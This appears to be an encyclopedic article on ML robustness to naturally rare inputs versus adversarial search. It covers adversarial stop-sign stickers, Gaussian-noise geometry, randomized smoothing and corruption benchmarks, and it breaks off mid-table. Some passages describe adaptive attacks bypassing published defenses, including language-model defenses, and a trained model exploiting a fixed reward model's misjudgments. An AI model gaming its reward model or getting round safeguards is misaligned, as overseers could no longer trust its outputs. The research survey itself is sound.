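# Robustness to naturally rare inputs and robustness to adversarial search

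## Rare failures met by chance and rare failures found by search

Robustness, in machine learning, is a model's ability to keep giving correct outputs when its inputs differ from its training data. Researchers study robustness both to naturally rare inputs and to adversarial search. Naturally rare inputs seldom occur in ordinary use, and nobody chose them for their effect on the model. In adversarial search, a person, a program or a training process chooses inputs because they make a given model fail. Developers train models against both kinds of failure, but progress on one may not bring progress on the other.

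Road vehicles provide an example of each. On 1 June 2020, a Tesla Model 3 in the fast lane of a highway in Taiwan drove into a cargo truck that lay overturned across the road. Fox News' *Tesla smashes into overturned truck while on Autopilot, report says* (2020) describes traffic-camera footage in which another vehicle slows and drives around the truck. According to local media, the driver, who was unhurt, told emergency responders that the car was on Autopilot, Tesla's feature for steering within a lane and braking for obstacles. A Taiwan News report listed in the AI Incident Database adds that the car barely missed a pedestrian. Overturned trucks are rare, and the car came across this one by chance.

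The other example is a stop sign with black and white stickers on it. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), an algorithm computed stickers that would make a road-sign classifier mistake the sign for a specific other sign. The classifier made that mistake in 100% of the laboratory images and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving vehicle. It was a research model, not the software of a car on sale, but *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports altered signs that consistently fooled a commercial system in real driving. An attack that fools one commercial system may not fool another. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested known attacks on several commercial systems and found that they worked every time against certain functions but much less often than expected overall. One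 likely reason is that commercial systems commonly keep a record of signs they have already detected.

Rare failures met by chance differ from those found by search in how the input came about, not in how it looks. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that either wind or a vandal can knock over a stop sign. The camera records the same scene either way. But wind knocks signs over at a low and roughly steady rate, while a vandal who has learned that fallen signs confuse cars can knock one over at every junction.

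### The error set and two measures on it

Rare failures met by chance and rare failures found by search come from the same set of inputs. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) calls this the error set, E, which contains every possible input that a classifier gets wrong. For a chat model, E also includes inputs that elicit a forbidden answer. Each model has its own error set, so retraining a model changes it.

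Two measures on E matter here. One is the failure probability, the chance that a random input falls in E:

P(x ∈ E), with x drawn from the inputs that the model meets in use.

The other is the distance d(x, E) from a normal input x to the nearest member of E. Ford and colleagues define adversarial robustness through it, as the probability that a normal input has no error within a distance ε:

P(d(x, E) > ε), with x drawn from the normal inputs.

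Distance is a natural measure for images, where one can add up the changes to the pixels. It is less natural for prompts to a chat model, so the measure there is effort, meaning the number of tries, the computing time or the money a searcher uses before the model fails.

The failure probability measures the volume of the error set E, while the distance measures how close E comes to an input. E can have a tiny volume and still be close to every input, like a net stretched through a room that fills almost none of the air but leaves nobody far from a thread. In some settings, one measure determines the other. For example, if the boundary of E is flat, the error rate under random noise determines the distance to the nearest error, but such a link is not guaranteed in general.

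### How far the two measures can separate

Suppose that a model fails on 1 input in 10,000. The chance that 10,000 random inputs contain at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%.

A tester who wants to be 95% sure of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 inputs needs to try about 30,000 random inputs. If the failure is ten times rarer, the tester needs ten times as many. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion times and is tested a million times at random. The chance of catching a failure is just under 0.1%, so the test would almost always give the same result as it would for a system that never fails.

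The probability of a failure on random inputs doesn't determine how quickly a searcher can find it, because that also depends on the feedback the searcher gets. Suppose a failure's trigger, meaning the input feature or combination of features that sets it off, consists of 20 yes-or-no features that must all be present. If each is present half the time, independently of the others, the full combination occurs about once in a million inputs. A searcher who learns only whether the model failed does little better than chance. If the searcher can also see a score that rises a little with every correct feature, testing the features one at a time reveals the whole trigger after about 20 tries.

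*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) measured such a gap on trained agents. One agent drove a simulated car and failed if it hit a wall; another kept a simulated humanoid body upright and failed if it fell. Each run showed only whether the agent failed, which gave little information to guide a search. The researchers therefore used failures from earlier, weaker versions of each agent, saved during training, which failed far more often, to train a predictor of which starting conditions were dangerous. The search then drew a batch of ordinary starting conditions, ran the finished agent only on the one the predictor rated most dangerous, and repeated this until the agent failed.

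| Agent | Episodes to a failure, random testing | Episodes to a failure, guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Simulated humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

The figures are medians over five agents in each setting. For the humanoid, a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure would have required more than 300,000 random episodes, which is more than were used to train it. Random testing needed about 77 hours, while the search needed 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. The search used only starting conditions from the distribution on which the agents had trained, so random testing could eventually have found the same failures. The method depends on the weaker versions failing in ways related to the final agent's failures. If they don't, the speed-up could disappear.

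A simpler search in the same study replayed the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. One humanoid agent had learned to handle all of them, so the search found no failures, but random testing showed that the agent still failed from other starting conditions.

### Standing in for chance

Naturally rare inputs are hard to collect, so researchers use two kinds of substitute. One is natural distribution shift, a change in the kind of unmodified data a model meets, such as photographs of the same types of object collected in a new way. The other is common corruptions, which are simulated. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied 15 types of noise, blur, weather and digital distortion, each at five severities, to test photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. These corruptions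 don't depend on the model being tested, so Hendrycks and Dietterich describe their measure as average-case performance and contrast it with worst-case performance on small changes tailored to the classifier.

Unaltered photographs can still come from a search for failures. ImageNet-A's makers built the test set by downloading many labelled photographs from Flickr and other sites and keeping those that one classifier, a ResNet-50, got wrong. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) lists ImageNet-A among natural shifts because nobody edited the pictures, but marks it as adversarially filtered. For the question of transfer, selecting the pictures because a model failed on them matters more than leaving them unedited.

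### Attackers, budgets and training against them

A claim that a model resists attack means little without a threat model, which specifies the kind of attack. According to Carlini and colleagues, a threat model states what the attacker wants, knows about the system, and can do. An attacker with "white-box" access knows the model and all its parameters, while one with "black-box" access can only send inputs and see the outputs.

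Image research usually limits the attacker with a perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), which is the largest change allowed to an input. Under the L-infinity norm, no pixel can change by more than ε. Under the L2 norm, the square root of the summed squared changes can't exceed ε, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly.

Gilmer and colleagues object that real attackers do not keep to such budgets. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag. The norms also do not match what people notice. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible, yet for most pictures it is a large change in any of these norms. Carlini and colleagues grant that the threat model is highly limited, but defend it as a well-defined exercise, arguing that a model that fails within a small budget will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers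 too. This argument does not show that a model that withstands attacks within the budget is safe outside it. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) adds that small norm-bounded changes do not capture natural variation in lighting, weather or camera defects.

Adversarial training puts the attacker inside the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

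min over θ of the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

θ stands for the model's parameters, x for an input, y for its correct label, δ for a change to the input, S for the set of changes within the budget, and L for the loss, which is high when the model's answer is bad. The inner maximization is the attack. It usually starts from a random point within the budget, computes which small change to the pixels would raise the loss fastest, takes a step in that direction, moves back inside the budget if necessary, and repeats. The outer minimization is the training, which adjusts θ to lower the loss on the altered image. The attack has to be rerun throughout training because each adjustment to θ changes the error set.

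Mądry and colleagues reached 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, against the strongest attacks they tried. If the inner maximization finds the worst change in S, the set of permitted changes, and the loss there is still small, then no change in S fools the model on that input, but changes outside S still might.

In practice the inner search may also stop short, and a defense can look strong only because the attack on it was weak. Some defenses, for example, scramble the gradients that an attack follows without removing the errors. Researchers therefore call for adaptive attacks, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines as attacks constructed after the defense is completely specified, with knowledge of it, and restricted only by the threat model. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr,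 Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all 13 published defenses they examined, although almost all of them had come with their own adaptive tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 defenses for language models, most of them with success rates above 90%, although the majority had originally reported rates near zero.

### Transfer in two directions, and how to test for it

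Transfer means that training against one kind of failure also improves robustness to the other. Training on varied natural data may shrink the error set E and leave less for an adversarial search to find, but the search can still succeed if any of the remaining errors are within its reach.

Inferring natural robustness from adversarial robustness seems easier to justify than the reverse, but it depends on whether the inputs available to the adversary include those that occur naturally. Carlini and colleagues argue that if a powerful adversary who is trying to make a system misbehave cannot do so, this is strong evidence that no unforeseen randomness will either. But an adversary limited to faint pixel changes never tries an overturned truck. Training against such an adversary might even do harm, by pushing the model toward features that hold up under pixel changes but fail when the scene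 changes. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) notes earlier work in which adversarial training lowered robustness to distribution shift, but finds that adversarial perturbations can raise it in specific regimes. The effect therefore has to be tested experimentally in each case.

A fair experiment measures the same model on naturally rare inputs and under adversarial search, before and after the training being tested, and uses adaptive attacks for the adversarial measurement. It also has to control for ordinary accuracy, because a model that is better at everything will usually do better on unusual data as well. Taori and colleagues illustrate this with two models, one that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on shifted data, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second model scores one point higher on shifted data, but its accuracy falls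 14 points from the standard test, while the first model's falls only 5.

Their remedy is to compare each model with what its standard accuracy predicts. Write acc₁ for accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ for accuracy on the shifted one, and β(acc₁) for the shifted accuracy that is normal at a given standard accuracy, which they obtain by fitting a line to models that had no special robustness training. The effective robustness of a model f is then

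ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Suppose ordinary models with 80% standard accuracy score 68% on the shifted data, and those with 90% score 78%. A model with 80% standard accuracy that scores 75% on the shifted data then has an effective robustness of +7 points, and a model with 90% that scores 76% has an effective robustness of −2 points.

A high ρ can still be a bad bargain, since a training method may raise it while lowering both accuracies. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, which compares a model f′ that received the robustness training with the model f from which it derives:

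τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f).

If the training turned an ordinary 90/78 model into the 80/75 one, ρ would rise from 0 to +7, but τ would be −3, so the original model would be the better choice for shifted data. A method is useful only if both ρ and τ are positive.

### Where a rare trigger comes from

The failure probability describes how often chance produces a trigger, as it did on the highway in Taiwan. An outside searcher can also find one on purpose, and how much effort this takes depends on the searcher's access and feedback. The system's own training process is a third source of triggers, even when no one intends harm. Developers often train a language model on grades from a second model, called a reward model. Each update makes highly graded answers more likely, whether they are good or the reward model has misjudged them. Gilmer and colleagues connect adversarial robustness in general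 with Goodhart's law, the observation that a metric stops being useful once it becomes a target for optimization.

Who moves first also matters. Gilmer and colleagues note that a defender has a large advantage if the attacker must commit first, because the defender can then collect the attacker's inputs and train on them. The positions are reversed when a reward model stays fixed while another model trains against it, because the training process can adapt to the reward model using the score from every attempt.

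## Random noise and the nearest error in image classifiers

The strongest argument for treating random and adversarial failures as one problem comes from Gaussian noise, a simulated stand-in for naturally rare inputs. It shifts each pixel value of an image by a separate random amount, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. For a linear classifier and a given σ, the share of noisy copies the model gets wrong exactly determines the distance from the original image to the nearest error. Ford and colleagues used this fact as a baseline and found that ordinary neural networks come close to the same relation.

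### The formula for a flat boundary

Suppose a classifier separates two classes with a flat boundary, as a linear model does. Let x₀ be an image on the correct side, at L2 distance d from the boundary, and assume that the noise doesn't change what the picture shows. Everything beyond the boundary is then an error. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry x₀ across it. However many pixels the image has, that part is a single number from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the noisy image is an error if the number exceeds d. The error rate μ is therefore

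μ = P(σZ > d) = Φ(−d/σ),

where Z is a standard normal variable and Φ(t) is the probability that Z is below t. Solving for d gives

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

If pixel values range from 0 to 1 and a linear model has an error rate of 1% under noise with σ = 0.1, the nearest error is at a distance of −σΦ⁻¹(0.01), or about 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 numbers, so the noise added to it has a total length of about σ√3,072 = 5.54. The nearest error is therefore more than 20 times closer to the original image than a typical noisy image is, even though the model classifies 99% of noisy images correctly.

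This gap comes from the number of dimensions. If each image had only three numbers, a typical noisy copy would be 0.17 away from the original, closer than the nearest error. With 3,072 numbers, random noise is spread over so many directions that very little of it points toward the boundary, while an attacker can put the whole change into that one direction.

Making the model more reliable in noise of the same strength moves the nearest error surprisingly little:

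| Error rate at σ = 0.1 | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.37 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.60 |

From the first row to the last, the model makes ten million times fewer errors, while the distance to the nearest error grows by a factor of about 2.6. The distance grows slowly because the tails of a bell curve thin out so fast that a small step outward removes most of the remaining probability. Even with much stronger noise, σ = 0.6, the error rate would have to fall below 10⁻¹⁵ before the nearest error was more than 5 away. Ford and colleagues note that changes smaller than 5 can be almost imperceptible on ImageNet photographs.

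Tolerating stronger noise helps more. The distance to the nearest error is proportional to the noise level σ, so a model that keeps its 1% error rate when σ doubles has doubled that distance.

The formula also shows that a weaker goal would guarantee little against an attacker. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* proposes "probabilistic robustness", which requires a model to withstand most perturbations instead of all of them, to avoid the loss of accuracy and extra computation of adversarial training. If the perturbations are Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 and the model may fail on 1% of them, a linear model can meet the requirement with an error at a distance of 0.23 from the original input.

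### How closely real networks follow it

Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues measured both sides of the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the model got 1% of noisy copies wrong, then searched for the nearest error with the gradient-following attack that adversarial training uses. For a linear model, the distance to the nearest error would be 2.33 times that noise level, and most test images came close to this ratio. The search can miss the nearest error, so some true distances may be smaller than the measured ones.

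For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, the rate of one error in random noise gave a fair estimate of the distance to that error, but a different error was much closer. In noise with σ = 0.08, the model labeled 0.1% of the noisy copies as a miniature poodle. A flat boundary with that error rate would be 0.246 from the photograph, and a search for an image that the model would label as a miniature poodle succeeded at 0.189. A search for any wrong label found an error at 0.024, where the model labeled the panda as an indri, a kind of lemur.

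*Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), describes the same geometry. Most networks fail only under very strong random noise, and in a plot along two random directions the decision boundary is usually far from the image. Yet nearly every image has some directions in which the boundary is very close. Linear classifiers also tolerate random noise, so the review suggests that networks, too, have simple boundaries near their data.

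If noise errors and adversarial errors come from the same nearby boundary, then moving that boundary farther away should reduce both. Ford and colleagues compared ordinary models with models trained on noisy images and, for CIFAR-10, with the adversarially trained model that Mądry and colleagues had released. On average, both kinds of training increased the noise level a model could tolerate and the distance to its nearest error. Noise training had the larger effect on noise tolerance, and adversarial training had the larger effect on distance. The adversarially trained model also deviated most from the predicted relationship between the two, with errors farther away than its performance in noise would predict.

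Robustness transferred in both directions, but neither kind of training replaced the other. Both methods helped with some simulated corruptions but made the CIFAR-10 models worse in fog and at low contrast.

Training on noise doesn't bring error rates close to those in the lower rows of the table either. A CIFAR-10 model trained with σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of its noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images. The failures were spread over many images rather than concentrated in a few hard ones. For a model trained and tested at σ = 0.1, about 40% of the test images had an error rate of at least 1 in 1,000.

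### The exception: handwritten digits

The relation broke down for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model for MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. It resists small L-infinity changes, but Ford and colleagues found that it did worse in most kinds of noise than an ordinary model:

| Test images | Ordinary model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.2% | 98.4% |
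| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | 96.9% | 78.2% |
| Pepper noise, which blots out random pixels | 81.4% | 27.5% |
| Random small shifts of the pixels | 89.5% | 93.2% |

The likely explanation is that a model can round each MNIST pixel to black or white, since nearly all of them are already close to one or the other. If no pixel may change by more than 0.3, for example, rounding at the midpoint undoes the attack. Gaussian noise has no such limit. With σ = 0.3, it pushes about one black pixel in twenty past the midpoint, and rounding then turns those pixels white. Because rounding is sharply nonlinear, the formula for flat boundaries doesn't apply.

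Computing the exact distance to the nearest error is infeasible for large networks, but measuring accuracy in noise is easy, so the published version of the study recommends error in noise as a test for new defenses. The study examined several published defenses that merely scrambled the gradients, such as JPEG compression and random resizing of the image. None of them improved accuracy in noise, so the test would have caught them. But the MNIST model would also have failed the test, although it really was robust within its own budget. A poor result in noise is therefore reason to suspect a defense, but it does not prove that the defense has failed.

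### What follows for every model

The formula assumes a flat boundary, but the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from the 1970s, holds for any model. An isoperimetric problem is to find the shape with the smallest boundary for its size. In the plane, that shape is a disc. For a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, the problem is to find the set with a given probability that gains the least probability when it expands by a distance ε in every direction. That set is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary.

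Let E be a model's error set, and let μ, below one half, be the probability that a noisy copy of x₀ falls in E. The theorem states that

P(a noisy copy lies within ε of E) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ).

Now let ε* be the median distance from a noisy copy to its nearest error. At ε = ε* the left side is one half. Since Φ⁻¹(½) = 0, it follows that

ε* ≤ −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

The right side is the same distance as in the linear case, but here it is an upper limit. For a given error rate in noise, no model can keep its errors further from the median noisy image than a model with a flat boundary. For the median noisy copy at σ = 0.1 to be at least 0.5 from any error, the error rate in that noise can't exceed about 3 in ten million. The five models that Ford and colleagues tested were already close to the limit, so any large gain in robustness around noisy images would require fewer errors in noise.

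Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) proved an earlier result of similar form in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. For a simple, high-dimensional artificial dataset, their bound relates a model's error rate to the average distance from an input to the nearest error.

Under the inequality, a low error rate in noise allows the nearest error to be far away but doesn't guarantee it, so low error is necessary but not sufficient for robustness around noisy images. Suppose a model's errors form thin parallel sheets, 0.02 apart, each a billionth as thick as the gap between them. Noise with σ = 0.1 lands in a sheet about once in a billion tries. If the errors instead lay beyond a single flat boundary, that rate would put the nearest error 0.60 away, but with the sheets no image is more than about 0.01 from an error.

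The inequality also doesn't limit the distance from the clean image to the nearest error. A model could be right on everything within 5.54 of a CIFAR-10 image and wrong on everything beyond. It would fail on about half of all noisy copies at σ = 0.1, yet no attack smaller than 5.54 on the clean image could succeed. Real networks don't behave this way, but the example shows why the inequality alone can't prove that a model with errors in noise must have errors close to its clean images. The argument relies on the measurements for that step.

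### Turning noise robustness into a guarantee

Randomized smoothing avoids the problem of the sheets by changing the classifier. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) define a smoothed classifier g from any base classifier f. For an image x, g returns the class that f assigns most often across all noisy copies of x.

If f gives the leading class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, no change to x with an L2 norm below

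R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the answer of g. With two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A and the radius becomes σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The share of noisy copies on which f disagrees with the leading class is μ = 1 − p_A, so this is the linear formula again, −σΦ⁻¹(μ). For example, with σ = 0.25 and 99% of the vote, R is 0.58.

The proof looks for the worst base classifier that fits the known vote. An attacker who shifts the image by δ also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Among all classifiers that give the leading class a share p_A of the original cloud, the one that loses most from the shift has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Its share after the shift is

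Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The flat boundary is the best case in the isoperimetric inequality, because it keeps errors as far as possible from noisy images. For a smoothed classifier it is the worst case. The thin sheets show why the two differ. They come close to every image, but at σ = 0.1 they hold about a billionth of the vote wherever the attacker moves the image, so g never returns their label.

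The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier g, and the underlying network f may remain easy to attack. Noise robustness becomes adversarial robustness here because g takes a vote among f's predictions on noisy copies of the image, so the result doesn't show that noise training makes a single network safe. Cohen and colleagues still trained f on noisy images, because a network that has never seen them usually classifies them badly. On ImageNet, their smoothed classifier gave the right answer with a certified radius of at least 0.5 for 49% of test images.

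### What the certificate costs and covers

Nobody can exactly compute a neural network's vote over noisy copies of an image, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 copies. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet image and left up to a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. Predicting a class without a certificate needs far fewer copies, and took 0.15 seconds with 100. The procedure abstains if the vote is too close. An attacker can therefore make it abstain often, even when the guarantee still holds, by finding a change that brings the leading classes nearly level.

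The sample size also limits the certified radius. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label, the radius is only about 4σ. *Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities* (2020) contrasts this with the length of the noise, which is σ times the square root of the number of dimensions. An ImageNet input of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 color values, so at σ = 0.25 a typical noisy copy is about 97 away from the original. The classifier has to handle random changes of that size to be certified against adversarial changes of at most about 1.

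Increasing σ raises the cap but obscures the image. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, ordinary accuracy fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1. They point out that higher-resolution images can tolerate more noise before their content disappears, which eases the trade-off.

Protection under the L-infinity norm is much weaker. An attacker who can change each of the 150,528 values by ε can produce an L2 change of 388ε, so a certified L2 radius of 0.5 covers only ε = 0.0013, about a third of one step on the 255-step brightness scale. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for a broad class of noise distributions, the largest certifiable L-infinity radius shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the dimension, so switching to another distribution in that class does not avoid the problem.

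Results in the L2 setting have improved a great deal, partly because of better denoising. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, placed a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, in front of a standard classifier without retraining either model. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, noticed that the denoiser estimates some noise incorrectly and so distorts the images the classifier receives. They searched for noise that made the classifier fail after denoising and trained the classifier on the resulting images.

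| ImageNet accuracy certified at | L2 radius 0.5 | L2 radius 1.0 | L2 radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 12% |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 71% | 54% | 13% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 74% | 64% | 29% |

The rows use different classifiers, and the last one uses only 100 images, so its margin of error is about nine points either way. A comparison within the 2025 study is more useful for judging transfer because it uses the same type of classifier and denoiser. Fine-tuning on randomly drawn noise gave 68% at radius 0.5, and fine-tuning on noise found by adversarial search gave 74%. Adversarial search during training seems to have improved the classifier's votes on random noise, but a difference of six images is weak evidence.

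Work in 2026 has focused on how much computation certification takes and on the remaining chance of error. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) treats the network as linear near each image and calculates how noise passes through it. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, this made certification nearly ten times faster than standard smoothing, with higher certified accuracy.

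Unlike smoothing, the approach in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) needs no random sampling. It uses networks whose output can change by at most a known multiple of the change in the input. If the leading class is far enough ahead, no small change can overturn it, and this guarantee is certain rather than very probable. The largest model, with two billion parameters, certified 22.4% of ImageNet images at radius 1.0, up from 14.2% for an earlier model of this type but still far below the figures for smoothing at the same radius.

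*Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet imply model security. A sticker on a stop sign changes the image by far more than any radius in the table, so the certificates do not cover it.

### Where the errors lie

Distance to the nearest error doesn't show whether the error is reasonable. An image halfway between two classes is hard for anyone to classify, so getting it wrong is a different kind of failure from getting an obvious case wrong. Nobody can calculate the true border between two classes of photographs, so Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, made a dataset whose true class borders can be calculated.

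Each Squiggles image is 60 × 60 pixels and shows a curve, and the task is to tell whether the curve crosses itself. A formula with adjustable parameters draws each curve, and a program computes the correct label. The researchers could estimate how close an image was to the true border between the two classes by changing the parameters until the label flipped. They trained a network on 66 million images without repeating any, and it reached 98.75% accuracy on new ones.

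The remaining mistakes were mostly on hard images. About 53% of them were within the smallest measured distance of the true border, compared with 6% of ordinary images. Many showed crossings that a person could easily miss.

By contrast, an adversarial attack on the pixels with an L2 budget of 0.15, a change that is very hard to see, cut accuracy from 98.75% to 12.86%. It succeeded on almost any image, whether near the true border or far from it, and often on curves with an obvious crossing. The network therefore had errors close to nearly every image, despite its high accuracy on ordinary tests.

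These errors were on inputs that the drawing process could hardly ever produce. When Kindermans and Staats let the attack change only the parameters of the curve, so that every result was a genuine Squiggle, accuracy stayed at 94.8% even under the most effective attack. The few successful attacks tended to be on ambiguous curves. Even with plentiful ordinary training data, the network had learned little about inputs just outside that data.

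Gaussian noise fills in some of that space. After training with noise of σ = 0.08, the network kept 92.84% accuracy under the same pixel attack, and most of its remaining errors were close to the true border. The linear formula helps explain this accuracy. If a flat boundary is 0.15 away from an image, noise of σ = 0.08 causes errors about 3% of the time, so the network could withstand this attack without being extremely reliable in noise. The attack was still far more effective than random noise of the same size.

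Noise training transferred to attacks much better here than Ford and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but the conditions were unusually favorable. The labels were exact, and the training set was about 55 times the size of ImageNet's. The task needed that much data, since a network trained on about 33,000 images reached only 89.35% accuracy even without an attack.

Larger images also made the defense harder. At 120 × 120 pixels, an attack with the same strength per pixel, which has an L2 budget of 0.30, reduced the noise-trained network's accuracy to 88.52%. Kindermans and Staats don't expect noise training to scale indefinitely, because the space around the data grows quickly with the size of the attack. They predict that networks trained on a dataset like ImageNet would still make adversarial errors even with more images and cleaner labels, though noise training would help somewhat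 more than it does now.

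## Fog, blur and other simulated image corruptions

A formula links a model's errors under Gaussian noise to its adversarial errors, but none exists for fog, blur or poor contrast, so researchers have to measure whether robustness transfers. Most use two benchmarks, ImageNet-C and its small-image counterpart CIFAR-10-C. Their results on adversarial training range from a gain of nine percentage points to a loss of ten.

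### The benchmarks and their scores

Hendrycks and Dietterich's ImageNet-C contains 75 altered versions of each ImageNet validation photograph, one for each of 15 corruptions at each of five severities. Most of the corruptions imitate something that happens to real cameras or files. Gaussian noise appears in low light, motion blur when the camera moves quickly, and impulse noise when bits flip. Each picture gets its own simulated fog pattern. The benchmark is meant to test models on corruptions they haven't seen, so Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these 15.

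Some studies report average accuracy over all corruptions and severities. Others report the mean corruption error, or mCE, which first compares the model with a baseline on each corruption c:

A model's corruption error on corruption type c, CE(c), is the sum of its error rates on c over the five severities, divided by the same sum for the baseline.

The mCE is the average of the 15 ratios, written as a percentage, and lower is better. The original baseline is AlexNet, from 2012. The newer ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7, so it makes about three quarters as many errors as AlexNet on corrupted images. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that most of this improvement came from higher accuracy on uncorrupted images, since corruption lowered accuracy about as much in ResNets as in AlexNet.

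File formats also affect the scores. The published ImageNet-C pictures are lightly compressed JPEG files. Ford and colleagues tested an ImageNet model trained on Gaussian noise under the most severe noise in the benchmark. It scored 57% when they added the noise in memory and 10% on the published files, though people can barely see the difference. Small score gaps between studies may therefore not reflect real differences in robustness.

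### The dispute over adversarial training

Ford and colleagues found that the adversarially trained model from Mądry and colleagues averaged 80.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, against 76.3% for an ordinary model. It was much more accurate on images with a simulated frosted glass effect (80.2% against 51.1%), but much less accurate at the most severe contrast setting (55.3% against 85.7%) and in the most severe fog (44.2% against 76.6%).

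Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, tested two published ImageNet models trained with L-infinity adversarial perturbations. Both did about ten points worse on ImageNet-C than ordinary networks of the same size. The larger model's accuracy was 4.6% in fog, compared with 49.1% for the ordinary network, and 9.3% at altered contrast, compared with 42.8%. It did better than the ordinary network only on snow and pixelated images.

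Earlier studies had mostly tested existing adversarially trained models, with perturbation budgets chosen for resisting attacks. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, trained their own models and varied the budget. Training with the usual budget of 8/255 did not improve accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, but a budget of 1/255 raised it by eight points.

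| Study and dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Ford and colleagues, CIFAR-10-C | 76.3% | 80.9% |
| Rusak and colleagues, ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 | 39.2% | 29.1% |
| Rusak and colleagues, ImageNet-C, ResNet-152 | 45.0% | 35.0% |
| Kireev and colleagues, CIFAR-10-C, ε = 8/255 | 74.5% | 73.8% |
| Kireev and colleagues, CIFAR-10-C, ε = 1/255 | 74.5% | 82.7% |
| Kireev and colleagues, 100 ImageNet classes, best ε | 47.5% | 47.7% |

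The budget, also called the radius, explains a good part of the disagreement. A larger radius lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and accuracy on corrupted images falls with it. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 in Rusak and colleagues' study scored 60.5% on unaltered photographs, about 15 points below an ordinary ResNet-50. It also scored ten points lower on corrupted photographs, but that may be mostly due to its general loss of accuracy. Its relative robustness is clearly negative, but its effective robustness could still be positive, depending on how well ordinary models with 60% accuracy on unaltered photographs handle the same corruptions.

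The dataset matters at least as much as the radius. With the best radius, adversarial training gained only 0.2 points on the ImageNet classes, or 0.9 with an L2 budget instead of an L-infinity one. On larger photographs, a well-chosen radius therefore avoids the loss that Rusak and colleagues found but doesn't reproduce the gain seen on CIFAR-10. The network also matters. At the usual radius, Ford and colleagues' wide network gained almost five points and Kireev and colleagues' smaller one lost a little, although their training settings also differed.

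Kireev and colleagues chose the radius using the test corruptions, which could have inflated their results. When they chose it again using four spare corruptions instead, they got the same radius in almost every case, and the test scores didn't change.

For transfer, the best radius is awkwardly small. With L2 budgets, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C peaked at ε = 0.1 and was back at the level of ordinary training by ε = 1:

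| L2 budget in training | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
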